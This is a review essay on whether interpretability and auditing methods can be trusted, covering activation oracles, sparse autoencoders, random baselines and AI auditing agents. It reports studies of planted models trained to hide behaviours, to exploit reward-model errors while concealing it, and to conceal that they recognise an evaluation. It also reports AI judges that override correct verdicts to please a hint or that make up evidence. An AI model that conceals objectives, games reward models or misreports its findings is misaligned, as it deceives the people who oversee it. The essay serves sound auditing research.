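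Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction on philosophical grounds but accept the theorem. They see it as a new version of an old argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that if a computation only needs some mapping onto a physical system's states, almost any object computes almost anything. They reply that implementing an algorithm is different from being explained by it. They grant that a network implements every algorithm that some map can align with it, because the map gives control over the network, in that changing L through the map changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Whether the algorithm also explains the network depends on whether it helps predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training.

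They illustrate the difference with a circuit for the matching-pairs task. One unit, D₁, records whether the left pair matches. Another, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four shapes, and the output copies D₂. Nothing reads D₁. Now define two new variables:

L = D₁

R = "yes" if D₁ and D₂ agree, otherwise "no"

Under this recoding, the circuit carries out the auditor's algorithm exactly, with L as one of the causes of the answer. But to "change L" in the original circuit, she must also replace the rule that computes D₂. Many people would say the circuit doesn't really use L, and Geiger and colleagues trace this intuition to ideas about what makes a good explanation.

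Their account leaves an auditor in about the same position as Sutter and colleagues' work did, because she wants to know what a model will do when nobody is editing its activations. They are also too reassuring when they write that Sutter's team could not learn the required maps even with multi-layer reversible networks. The team did fail with the algorithm that copies the first shape, and with random networks tested on new names, but it learned such maps in most of the other experiments.

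### Dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results from AI. Researchers have produced plausible explanations of random networks using probes, SAEs, causal abstraction, maps of important pixels, and circuit discovery, which looks for a small part of a network that is sufficient for some behaviour.

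The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The auditor states which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations she would consider and how she measures error. She then reports her uncertainty and tests her explanation against explicit alternatives. If several explanations fit equally well, she reports all of them.

A tiny network shows how this can happen. Two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. An auditor who switches off B finds that A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and one who switches off A finds the same for B. Both results are correct, and the auditors can't use simplicity to choose between the two explanations because they are equally simple. Forcing units on while the input is off shows that both explanations are incomplete. If A is forced on, the output comes on, which contradicts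 "only B matters". Forcing B on contradicts "only A matters" in the same way.

The most basic rival is that the method would have found as much in a random network. To test this, the auditor repeats the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights and calculates:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a small test can reach the customary 5% threshold.

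*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to BERT, an older language model, using probes that detect whether a film review is positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 random copies at any layer. Probes can work on a random network because it still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a review depends on whether it contains "awful" or "superb". For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The other layers may well contain the information, but a probe's success on them is not evidence that training put it there.

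Real findings can hold up when compared with results from random layers. Probes on a small Pythia model estimated the location of a named place fairly well from the word vectors alone (R² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect). Sending those vectors through random layers lowered the figure to about 0.38. The trained layers improved on it slightly, and in the last layers the gap between trained and random was far too large to be chance.

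Beating a random network is a weak test, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* acknowledges. Under the framework, an auditor can also still set up the task so that her favourite explanation wins. She only has to report the set-up, so that readers can see, for example, that she considered just three concepts.

### SAEs with random parts

Random baselines are also a problem for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which find their own features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the features had interpretability scores about as good as those of features from trained models. These scores measure how well an automatically written label predicts where a feature is active.

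Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first checked whether SAEs find features that are known to exist. They made up 3,200 features, some common and some rare, and built artificial activations by adding about 20 of them at a time. Four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in these activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the best recovered 43%. Almost all of the recovered features were common, so an auditor using an SAE might miss a behaviour that a model shows only rarely.

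The team then used real language models to compare ordinary SAEs with versions in which some parts were random and stayed fixed or nearly fixed during training.

| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

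The "random" SAEs in this table were partly trained, which limits what can be concluded from it. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the feature's direction. The version with a fixed random decoder still learned its encoder. Another version let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at or above 0.8. This constraint still allows a large change. A vector of length 1 with a component of 0.8 along its starting direction can have a component of 0.6 at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The activations here had 2,304 dimensions, where a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature. Training could raise that to about 0.6, so this version may have learned a good deal.

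Korznikov and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that the standard scores aren't enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features. An auditor therefore shouldn't trust a feature labelled "flattery" just because its SAE scored well. She might not even find the feature again if she retrained the SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports a case in which SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights shared just 30% of their features.

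### What controls would have told the flattery auditor

The auditor in the flattery example could have run three kinds of control. Suppose she had 300 flattering and 300 plain replies, and each activation contained 4,096 numbers. (All figures in this example are invented.)

She could begin by randomly reassigning the labels "flattering" and "plain" among the replies and fitting the probe again. In 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 600 points perfectly, however they are labelled. A linear probe can therefore get 100% on the replies used to fit it even when the labels are nonsense, so limiting auditors to linear methods doesn't by itself protect against this. On new replies, the probe fitted to shuffled labels falls to about 50%. If the probe fitted to the real labels gets 95% on new replies, it has learned a pattern that holds beyond the replies used to fit it.

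Next, she could fit the probe on 20 copies of the assistant with random weights. If the best of them gets 80%, then p = 1/21, and the trained model passes the test. But she would also learn from the 80% that much of her result comes from words like "wonderful", which a probe can detect even in a random network.

Her audit passes both controls, but its conclusion is still false. Tests with shuffled labels and random networks can show that a finding is more than an artefact of the method, but they can't show that the auditor has named the concept correctly.

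For that she needs decoy concepts, which she tests the same way as the concept she suspects. She could take 199 concepts from a list someone else wrote, fit a probe for each, and measure how much each probe's score rises from the old assistant to the new one. If flattery comes 12th out of 200, behind "excitement", "exclamation marks" and "celebration", the rise is not specific to flattery, and she can use the concepts ranked above it to decide what else to test. She doesn't have to think of enthusiasm herself, but the list has to include it or something close to it.

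The choice of decoys matters as much as the choice of concepts. If the decoys had been maritime law, tax forms and volcanoes, flattery would have ranked first.

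## Does the wording of a question change what an activation reader reports?

An auditor who tests decoy concepts has to fit a probe for each one. With an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations, she can instead ask whether the assistant is flattering the user. But the oracle receives her question along with the activations, so its answer may be based on either.

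### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the target, the model the auditor wants to investigate. To ask about three tokens of a reply, the auditor follows four steps.

1. She runs the target on the text and saves its activations for the three tokens at one layer.
2. She writes a prompt for the oracle with the layer number, three placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
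3. While the oracle processes the prompt, she adds each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at one of the placeholders, early in the network:

   h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, so the formula rescales v to the length of h without changing its direction. The oracle then writes its answer as any language model would.

Untrained copies can do this only to a limited extent, so Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some examples pair activations from a conversation with questions about the assistant's instructions, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate. Others are classification tasks rewritten as yes/no questions. In the rest, the oracle has to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after the activations. The researchers know the right answer to every example because they have the text.

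The oracles can also sometimes give an answer that isn't in the text. In one test, an oracle read activations from models trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, even though it had been trained only on activations from the unmodified model.

### Why a question can supply the answer

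An oracle's training may encourage it to answer from the question alone. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, criticise the dataset that supplies the questions about instructions. They think the activations often don't contain the answer in a form the oracle can easily retrieve, in which case training rewards good guesses.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by about 10%, and that the oracles also confabulated confidently. When asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle answered that users had chosen a certain brand name because it was memorable. On one evaluation, some oracles attempted to reproduce the preceding text instead of answering the question. The team used a single, narrow set of questions in training and suspects that this worsened both the sensitivity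 to wording and the confabulation, so better oracles may shift by less than 10%.

The team's natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe an activation without a question, also confabulate. But the researchers found the oracles' confabulations harder to detect, because an oracle can fit its answer to the question. They argue that unprompted output is therefore stronger evidence. Their example is a version of Claude that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian long before the model switched languages. If the team had asked an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, a "yes" could have been a guess.

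Whether this is right depends on how diagnostic each tool's output is. The next table applies the argument to the flattery audit, with invented numbers. The auditor initially gives flattery a 50% probability, and the only alternative is enthusiasm.

| Result | Chance if the assistant flatters | Chance if it is merely enthusiastic | Flattery, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle answers "yes" to "Is this flattery?" | 90% | 60% | 60% |
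| Oracle answers "no" | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Open readout mentions flattery | 30% | 3% | 91% |
| Open readout doesn't mention it | 70% | 97% | 42% |

With these numbers, an unprompted mention of flattery is far stronger evidence than a "yes". But an open readout that doesn't mention flattery is weaker evidence of its absence than a "no", because a short description leaves out most of what an activation contains. An auditor who wants to rule out a concept may therefore still need to ask about it.

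### The same activations with three questions

Jo (2026, *Committed Before Reasoning*) directly tested whether the wording of a question changes what an activation reader reports. In the test prompt, a user wants to wash a car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Driving is the only sensible answer, since the car has to get there, but the open model Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs.

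Jo took 16 runs in which the model recommended walking and saved the activations from the recommendation, including the words that gave the answer. These should be easy for an oracle to read. Jo then changed only the question put to the oracle and counted how often it answered "walk".

| Question to the oracle | "Walk", out of 16 |
|---|---|
| What answer is this model going to give? | 2 |
| What is the model recommending? | 7 |
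| Is the model going to say walk or drive? | 11 |

The last question has only two possible answers, so guessing would give 8 hits on average, and 11 or more about 10% of the time. Jo had decided beforehand that roughly 10 hits would be enough to trust a question, but guessing would give 10 or more 23% of the time.

Guessing doesn't guarantee any hits on an open question, and the oracle can also fail by not answering. In an earlier version of the test, it gave no answer in at least four out of five attempts on 10 of the 16 runs. If it had guessed at random between two answers in the 14 runs where the first question failed, it would have had about 9 hits in total. Forcing the oracle to choose could therefore account for most of the rise from 2 to 11 hits.

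Jo argues that the oracle shouldn't be compared to a coin flip, because it favors one answer by default. When asked the two-way question about unrelated texts, such as recipes and arithmetic, it answered "drive" 19 times out of 23. At that rate, it would answer "walk" only about 3 times in 16, so 11 looks high. But its default may well be different for a text about a car wash.

The six runs in which Qwen recommended driving are a better check. An oracle that could read the answer should have reported "drive" in all six, especially if "drive" was its default, but this one did so in only three. Over all 22 runs it was right 14 times, and coin flips would get at least 14 right about one time in seven.

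The experiment is therefore good evidence that wording changes the report, because the three questions differed only in wording. It is much weaker evidence that the two-way question produces a correct report. It also covers only one model, one task and one layer.

Researchers can choose a wording by trying it on cases where they know the answer. For the secret-word test, Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions and used validation prompts to pick the better one. An auditor looking for an unknown behaviour has no such cases. If she tries several wordings on the model she suspects, she may stop at the one that confirms her suspicion.

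### Default answers and the order of the options

Jo's question names "drive" last, so the oracle may have been biased toward either that word or whichever option came last. Reversing the options would help tell these apart. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, gave their oracle the options in both orders.

They had trained a model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a prompt as a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They took activations from before the sign appeared and asked the oracle, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" For each order, they measured how strongly the oracle preferred "evaluation". Suppose that s is the preference due to the activation, and b is the advantage of being named first (negative if being named last helps). Then:

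"evaluation" named first: s + b

"deployment" named first: s − b

average of the two: s

Averaging the two orders removes the effect of position only if that effect is equally large in both. It doesn't remove a general preference for the word "evaluation", and both versions still present evaluation to the oracle as a possibility.

The team compared 18 ways of scoring the oracle, which differed in the layer, the exact prompt, and whether they used one order or the average. The best used a single order, with "deployment" first, and had a median AUROC of 0.632 across four sets of prompts. This is probably a little too high, because the team picked the best method by its score on those same prompts. A copy of the model without the oracle training reached 0.580 with its best method chosen the same way, so the training added little. The section sign may also be an imperfect label, because it tended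 to appear on prompts that the original model had described as test questions in its reasoning, but not on those where that model had said the user seemed to be evaluating it.

Oracles can also default to one answer on yes/no questions. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen often answered "no" regardless of the question. On a test of detecting sycophancy, this gave one oracle an accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance. But the same oracle had an AUROC of 0.83 when the team measured how much more probable "yes" was than "no" instead of using the answer itself.

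Suppose the oracle's preference for "yes" is −2 on sycophantic replies and −4 on the others. It answers "no" to everything, but still ranks every sycophantic reply above every other reply. A rewording that adds 3 to all the scores changes its answer to "yes" on the sycophantic replies without changing the ranking. Bauer and colleagues found that AUROC, which depends only on the ranking, was much less sensitive to phrasing than accuracy was.

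An auditor can ask the same question about the old and the new assistant and compare the scores. She would learn nothing from a single score of −2. Even with the comparison, she can't distinguish flattery from enthusiasm.

### Scoring a list of candidate answers

In a much larger experiment on the secret-word task, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, found that open questions were less reliable than questions that named the possible answers. This suggests that naming the answers does more than give an oracle material for guessing. The experiment combined 20 secret words, 100 prompts to the target and three questions to the oracle, which made 6,000 samples for each method on each of four oracles.

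In the free-text condition, the oracle wrote whatever it liked. In the list condition, the team had it score all 20 words. They computed the probability P(a) that the oracle would write each word a as its answer, then rescaled the results so that they add up to 1:

confidence in a = P(a) / (sum of P over all 20 words)

The word with the highest score counted as the answer.

| Oracle | Correct in free text | Correct with the list |
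|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% |

Guessing from the list would be right 5% of the time, so it can't explain the improvement. Nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing, and often repeated a word from the question it was asked. In 32–48% of these cases, the list method found the right word. There, the activations had evidently made the right word more probable than the other 19, but less probable than generic words.

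The list's confidence scores also separated right from wrong answers better than any other method's, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96. The more confident half of the answers was correct at least 90% of the time. Asking the oracle to rate its own confidence from 0 to 100 was useless. One oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and another gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong.

These results are consistent with the argument about cues. The question "Is the assistant flattering the user?" suggests one answer, while a list of 20 words suggests all of them equally. The auditor's favoured word has no advantage unless the oracle tends to score it highly anyway, which she can check by scoring the same list on a model without the secret.

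The list method does assume that the truth is on the list, as it always was in this experiment. Suppose the secret word is "leaf" and the list omits it. Say the oracle gives "moon" a probability of 0.2% and each of the other 19 words 0.001%. The confidence in "moon" is then:

0.2 / (0.2 + 19 × 0.001) ≈ 0.91

The auditor would see 91% confidence in a wrong word that the oracle had originally given a 1 in 500 chance. She can't just reject answers with a low original probability, because words like "secret" take most of the probability even when the correct word is on the list.

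Torrielli and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor looking for a hidden objective usually has no list, which they consider the most important case for auditing. They recommend asking the same question 20 times with some randomness and using the share of the most common answer as the confidence. On the secret-word task, this share had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.89 at the standard setting. Bauer and colleagues used a similar filter. Their oracle was right 46.6% of the time overall, but 94.3% when at least eight out of ten answers agreed, which happened in only 19.4% of cases.

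Repeating a question and comparing the answers can expose random confabulation, but it is probably less useful for detecting the effect of a leading question, which pushes every answer the same way. An oracle might answer "yes, to please the user" 20 times out of 20 because the auditor asked whether the assistant wanted to please the user. Repeating the test with different wordings would be more informative.

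### Does the oracle read the model or only its input?

Even an answer that is correct under every wording may reveal nothing about the target's inner workings. Activations contain a good deal of information about the text, so an oracle may reconstruct the text and answer from that, as a person could after only reading the conversation. Bauer and colleagues call this text inversion.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether activation readers reveal anything that isn't already in the text. One reader was a forerunner of activation oracles, trained on a narrower set of questions. Its tasks included naming a country's currency and the sport an athlete plays. With Llama 3.1 as both target and reader, the reader got 64% right on average, and so did an ordinary copy of the model that was given the text but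 no activations. With Ministral, the text-only copy got 68% right, compared with the reader's 61%.

The team then trained a model to rebuild the text from the activations and had an ordinary copy of Llama answer from the rebuilt text. This method was at least as accurate as the activation reader on four of the six tasks. Text inversion would therefore be enough to explain most of the reader's success, though the result doesn't prove that the reader uses it.

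Li and colleagues trained targets on biographies of 72 invented people to separate the target's knowledge from the reader's. In one version, the details fitted the names: Mohammad Aziz came from Pakistan and liked cricket. The reader named the right country 72% of the time. In another, they shuffled the details, so Mohammad Aziz came from France and liked skiing, and the reader's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original details better than the shuffled ones the target had learned, because it had been guessing from the names. When both the names and the details were made up, the reader got nothing right.

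The reverse test had a similar result. The team trained the reader on made-up people and gave it activations from a target that had not been trained on them. The reader still got 12–45% of the details right, depending on the question. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, since each kind of detail had at most ten possible values. But even the lucky guesses had to come from the reader, because the target had no information about the made-up countries and foods.

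Oracles don't always only reconstruct the target's text. The secret word never appears in that text, so an oracle that only reconstructed it would do no better than chance in the secret-word tests. Bauer and colleagues also asked oracles why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. The original oracle from Karvonen and colleagues scored 2.10 out of 5 when it received activations for the last 50 tokens, better than an ordinary copy of the model that had the full text. It scored 1.26 with only the last activation. These oracles had broader training than the reader in Li's experiments, which may explain part of the difference.

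Jo also examined activations from just before the recommendation. The oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, including five of the six that ended with "drive". Jo suggests that the model leans towards walking at first and sometimes switches late. To rule out text inversion, Jo checked whether the oracle was merely repeating nearby words. In eight cases the activations came from a passage that contained "drive" but not "walk", and the oracle still answered "walk" in five.

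This check doesn't rule out another kind of text inversion, in which the oracle recovers only the user's question from the activations and answers it. Because the oracle is an adapted copy of Qwen3-8B, which nearly always recommends walking, it would then output "walk" whatever the target was about to do. A copy of Qwen that received the same text without the activations would be a useful control.

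The auditor checking for flattery faces a similar problem. If an oracle describes the assistant as flattering, the output may be based on the sentence "What a wonderful question!", recovered from the activations. She could have made the same judgement by reading the reply, and she wouldn't learn from it what the assistant was computing.

Bauer and colleagues tried to reduce text inversion through better training questions. They had a language model split another model's written reasoning into two parts and write questions about the second part that were hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle received activations only from the first part. Replacing the old questions with these raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes to the training and the input raised it to 0.435.

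### Blind spots from the oracle's own training

An oracle can also fail to report a concept that is clearly present in the activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles to specialize in the model under suspicion, using versions of Qwen3-8B that each hid one of five words. These specialists did worse than non-specialist oracles.

The effect was largest for models that gave hints and whose secret-word training included no ordinary conversations. An oracle trained on the original Qwen named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and only 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. When a single model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave "moon" a much higher probability than "leaf", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. With models that refused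 to give hints, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

The information did reach the specialist oracles, since probes on their internal activations could still identify the hidden word far more often than chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva undid the oracle's training in a band of middle layers, the word became more probable in its answers again. A plausible explanation is that the hidden word left a trace in all the training activations, whatever the question, so it never helped the oracle choose the right answer and the oracle learned to ignore it.

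It isn't known whether this happens with anything other than secret words, but the flattery audit has the same structure. If the new assistant gushes in every reply, an oracle trained on its activations might learn to ignore enthusiasm, and could then answer "no" even when the auditor asks about enthusiasm in neutral words. Before relying on that answer, she should ask the same oracle the same question about another model known to gush, and see whether it answers "yes".

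## Do auditors follow their expectations when they search and read the evidence?

Even with good tools, an auditor has to decide where to look and what the results mean. She may look mainly where she expects a fault and interpret an unclear result as evidence of that fault. Researchers first studied this in people who read explanations of a model's output, and more recently in AI agents that do the investigating themselves.

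### People who read explanations

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked 950 people to judge the predictions of image classifiers. In one task, participants saw a photo of a bird, a prediction with the species name left out, and an explanation, such as a heatmap of the regions that influenced the classifier. They then judged whether the prediction was right. Depending on the explanation method, participants accepted 54–67% of the wrong predictions. The team attributed this to confirmation bias.

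Participants may instead have accepted most of the wrong predictions because the heatmaps barely helped them tell right from wrong and they assumed that classifiers are usually right. With the most common type of heatmap, they accepted 72.4% of the right predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones, so their acceptance raised the odds that a prediction was right by a factor of only 0.724 / 0.672 ≈ 1.08. The study also had no group without explanations, so we can't tell from its results whether the explanations made wrong predictions look right.

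*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) included two groups that saw no explanations. Its 136 participants each judged eight answers that an AI had supposedly given to questions about a short text. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants accepted 95% of the right answers and 48% of the wrong ones. In the two groups without explanations, 79% and 73% of the judgements were correct, compared with 81% and 77% in the best groups with explanations. The study was too small to rule out modest differences, but it shows that people accept wrong answers even without an explanation.

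The researchers also noticed a bias in themselves. While preparing the study, they looked at saliency maps, which highlight the words that most influenced a model's answer. They considered a map good if it highlighted the words they would have chosen themselves, and were disappointed if it didn't. But if a model answers for strange reasons, an accurate map should look strange. This is only an anecdote about three people, though they were specialists and showed the bias despite knowing how the maps worked.

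A year earlier, Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, had described the same danger in medicine. In their example, a doctor sees that a model's heatmaps highlight fat in the liver and, because she knows fatty liver is a disease, concludes that the model has learned to recognise it. Cinà and colleagues propose writing such an impression down as a testable hypothesis and calculating how well the explanations fit it. In one experiment, a classifier judged whether a red shape was big or small compared with the shapes around it. The hypothesis was that whenever the classifier got this right, at least 10% of the importance would fall on the red shape. A score like this leaves less room for wishful reading, but the auditor still chooses the hypothesis.

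Newer studies suggest that people often misread explanations because they don't know what an explanation can show. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an AI that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. One explanation used curves to show how an applicant's score would change if one feature changed. All nine tried to work out from the curves which features had mattered most for the current score, but the curves don't show that.

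The interviewers then showed participants three explanations side by side, which together contained all the answers. Participants often kept using the one they found most intuitive. They treated the others as confirmation when these seemed to agree with it, and disregarded them when they were hard to reconcile. This looks like confirmation bias, but people may also stick with the only explanation they think they understand. In an online study with 316 participants, a chatbot pointed out what an explanation couldn't show and then offered a more suitable one. This made people significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions, so at least part of the problem was missing knowledge.

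*Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) reports that when explanations didn't match, some participants used them to reinforce what they already believed, while others, especially those who were unsure, looked for inconsistencies.

Following an expectation isn't always a mistake. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias: A challenge for scalable oversight*, gave 192 people four difficult two-choice questions each and let them consult a chatbot. Participants knew the chatbot was usually but not always right. The answer it gave when asked directly was right on three of the four questions. The probability participants gave to that answer rose from about 53% before the conversation to 81% after it. Their final accuracy was 71%, slightly below the 75% they would have reached by always accepting the chatbot's answer.

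Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers, which made them defer less to the chatbot. Their odds on its answer rose about threefold on average, compared with fivefold in the other group. They did better than the other group when the chatbot was wrong, but not overall. In a second study, participants researched a chatbot's answers online and became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong. Biased searching could explain this, but the wrong answers could also have been plausible enough that the web seemed to support them.

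### An investigating agent with borrowed suspicions

None of these participants was auditing a model for hidden behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for that task. It uses planted-behaviour models, which researchers train to have a known hidden behaviour so that they can score an audit against the truth. There are 14 behaviours, such as agreeing with users who are wrong or withholding information from users who might harm animals. For each behaviour, the team made four versions of Llama 3.3, for a total of 56 models. They taught the behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess.

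The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. Each run had three steps.

1. The agent could chat with the target model and, in most settings, use one additional tool.
2. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, not counting the output of its tools.
3. It made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The run was a success if another language model judged that at least one guess captured it.

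The team repeated this 16 times for every model and setting, so each overall success rate comes from 896 runs.

One of the tools was Petri, a program that turns short scenario descriptions into conversations with the target. The team ran it on its 106 default scenarios, many of which give a model a chance to commit serious sabotage. The agent could then read summaries of the 50 conversations that Petri rated most concerning or bizarre.

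| Successful runs | Chat only | Chat and Petri summaries |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 behaviours | 35.5% | 30.9% |
| Defers to users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |
| Protects animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |

The summaries changed how agents searched. Agents that read them probed the target about a third as often as agents without them. Half of the runs with summaries used their probes to test ideas taken from Petri, such as that the model wanted to preserve itself. Agents without the summaries almost never raised these ideas. This change helped when the summaries pointed towards the planted behaviour and hurt otherwise.

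If the runs are independent, the gaps for the two individual behaviours are each more than four standard errors wide, which is too large to attribute to chance even though the team picked these two out of 14. Each row covers only four models, so the exact sizes may not carry over to others. The overall gap of 4.6 points is only about two standard errors wide, and chance alone would produce one that large about one time in 25.

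It is harder to tell whether the agents were biased or merely did less work. The token limit didn't force them to probe less, since the summaries didn't count towards it. But an agent that probes a third as often will miss more, even if it has no expectations. The gain on deferring to users also has a simpler explanation. This behaviour is easier to see over several turns, so the summaries of Petri's multi-turn conversations may have contained direct evidence of it. To separate the effects of expectation and effort, researchers could give some agents equally long summaries of unremarkable conversations and fix the number of probes.

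Agents also failed for reasons that had nothing to do with expectations. One tool let them have the target continue raw text, which can reveal things that a model hides in conversation. Agents never used it in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When the team had another model write varied inputs for the tool, the success rate rose from about 35% to 58%, a far larger change than the one Petri caused. Another tool pushed the target's activations toward honesty, but this often made models report faults they didn't have. The success rate fell to 22.3% as agents followed these false leads.

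One failure closely resembles the flattery audit. In one of the planted behaviours, the model becomes more and more peppy as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described the growing enthusiasm directly, but agents interpreted it as sycophancy and missed the behaviour. A lack of effort doesn't explain this well, because the right description was already in the summaries. The agents also had ten guesses, so they could have listed both sycophancy and enthusiasm.

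Even so, the agents may not have believed beforehand that this model was sycophantic. The word "sycophancy" may have come to mind more easily than "peppiness" because it names a well-known fault of AI models. If so, the agents' existing vocabulary misled them without any confirmation bias in the strict sense.

### Searching where the fault ought to be

An agent may also have its own expectations about where a fault comes from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which an aim had been planted. The aim is to exploit known errors in reward models, the models that rate answers during training, to get high scores from them.

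Its developers had trained the aim into the model in two stages. In pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of general text, they included documents about an invented Oxford study. The study lists 52 supposed errors of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. In post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves towards users, they taught it to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal this. To succeed, an agent had to find out that the model had learned of these errors as a documented phenomenon.

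Agents that could search only the pretraining data succeeded more often than agents that could search all the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the agents strongly expected the fault to come from post-training and searched mainly the post-training data when they had it. Agents without that data often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately.

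Their expectation was a reasonable one and even partly right, because post-training did teach the model to exploit the errors. It is also a good reason to search the post-training data first, but not to keep searching there. Suppose an agent gives post-training an 80% chance of containing the cause and pretraining 20%, and that a search in the right place finds the cause half of the time. (These numbers are invented.) After k searches of the post-training data that find nothing:

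P(post-training) = (0.8 × 0.5^k) / (0.8 × 0.5^k + 0.2)

This falls from 67% after one failure to 50% after two and 33% after three. An agent that follows its own prior should therefore switch to the pretraining data after about two failures.

The agent may not notice that it has failed. If it searched the post-training data for chocolate recipes, it would probably find many. These would show how the model acquired the habit, but not that the model had learned the habit was a documented error. An agent that expected the fault to be in the post-training data could easily mistake finding the recipes for progress.

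The amount of data could also explain the result. More data means more irrelevant search results, so an agent with limited time could miss the right document even without any expectations. Researchers could test this by hiding which stage of training each document came from. If agents with all the data then did as well as the others, their expectations caused the earlier gap.

### AI judges that know the expected verdict

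An overseer who gives an audit to an AI agent may also mention what she suspects. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested how such hints affect AI judges, which decide whether another agent has completed its task. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files to check for themselves. The study covered four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B) and five datasets, and automatic checks provided the true answers.

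Each judge first assessed a case three times without a hint, and the majority result was taken as its verdict. It then assessed the same case three more times with a note that contradicted this verdict. For example, if the judge had passed the agent's work, the judge would be told that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident that some requirements were unmet.

The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset, and it affected every judge on every dataset. Even a hedged remark from someone who had only skimmed the work overturned about 10%. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been moved correctly but still failed the work.

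Chance can explain some of these reversals, since a borderline case may be judged differently on a repeat, even with three runs. But the effect depended on what the note said. In a separate test, Sonnet 4.6 was asked to mark the errors present in a failed piece of work. It marked many more when a note asserted that an error was there, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". A note that named a reviewer but asserted nothing had about the same effect as an irrelevant note of the same length. Asking the judge to check for an error also influenced it far less than claiming that the error was present, so an overseer who suspects an error would do better to ask the judge to check for it.

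In most of their harmful reversals, the two Claude judges investigated much as they had without the note and reached the right conclusion, then overrode it to agree with the note. The team used three AI systems, including Opus 4.7 itself, to compare each judge's work with and without the note. This pattern appeared in 67% of Sonnet's harmful reversals and 75% of Opus's. The other two judges more often stopped early or made up evidence. The Claude judges also reversed correct verdicts more often in longer investigations, but this doesn't show that checking made them more biased, because hard cases may both take longer and leave more room for doubt.

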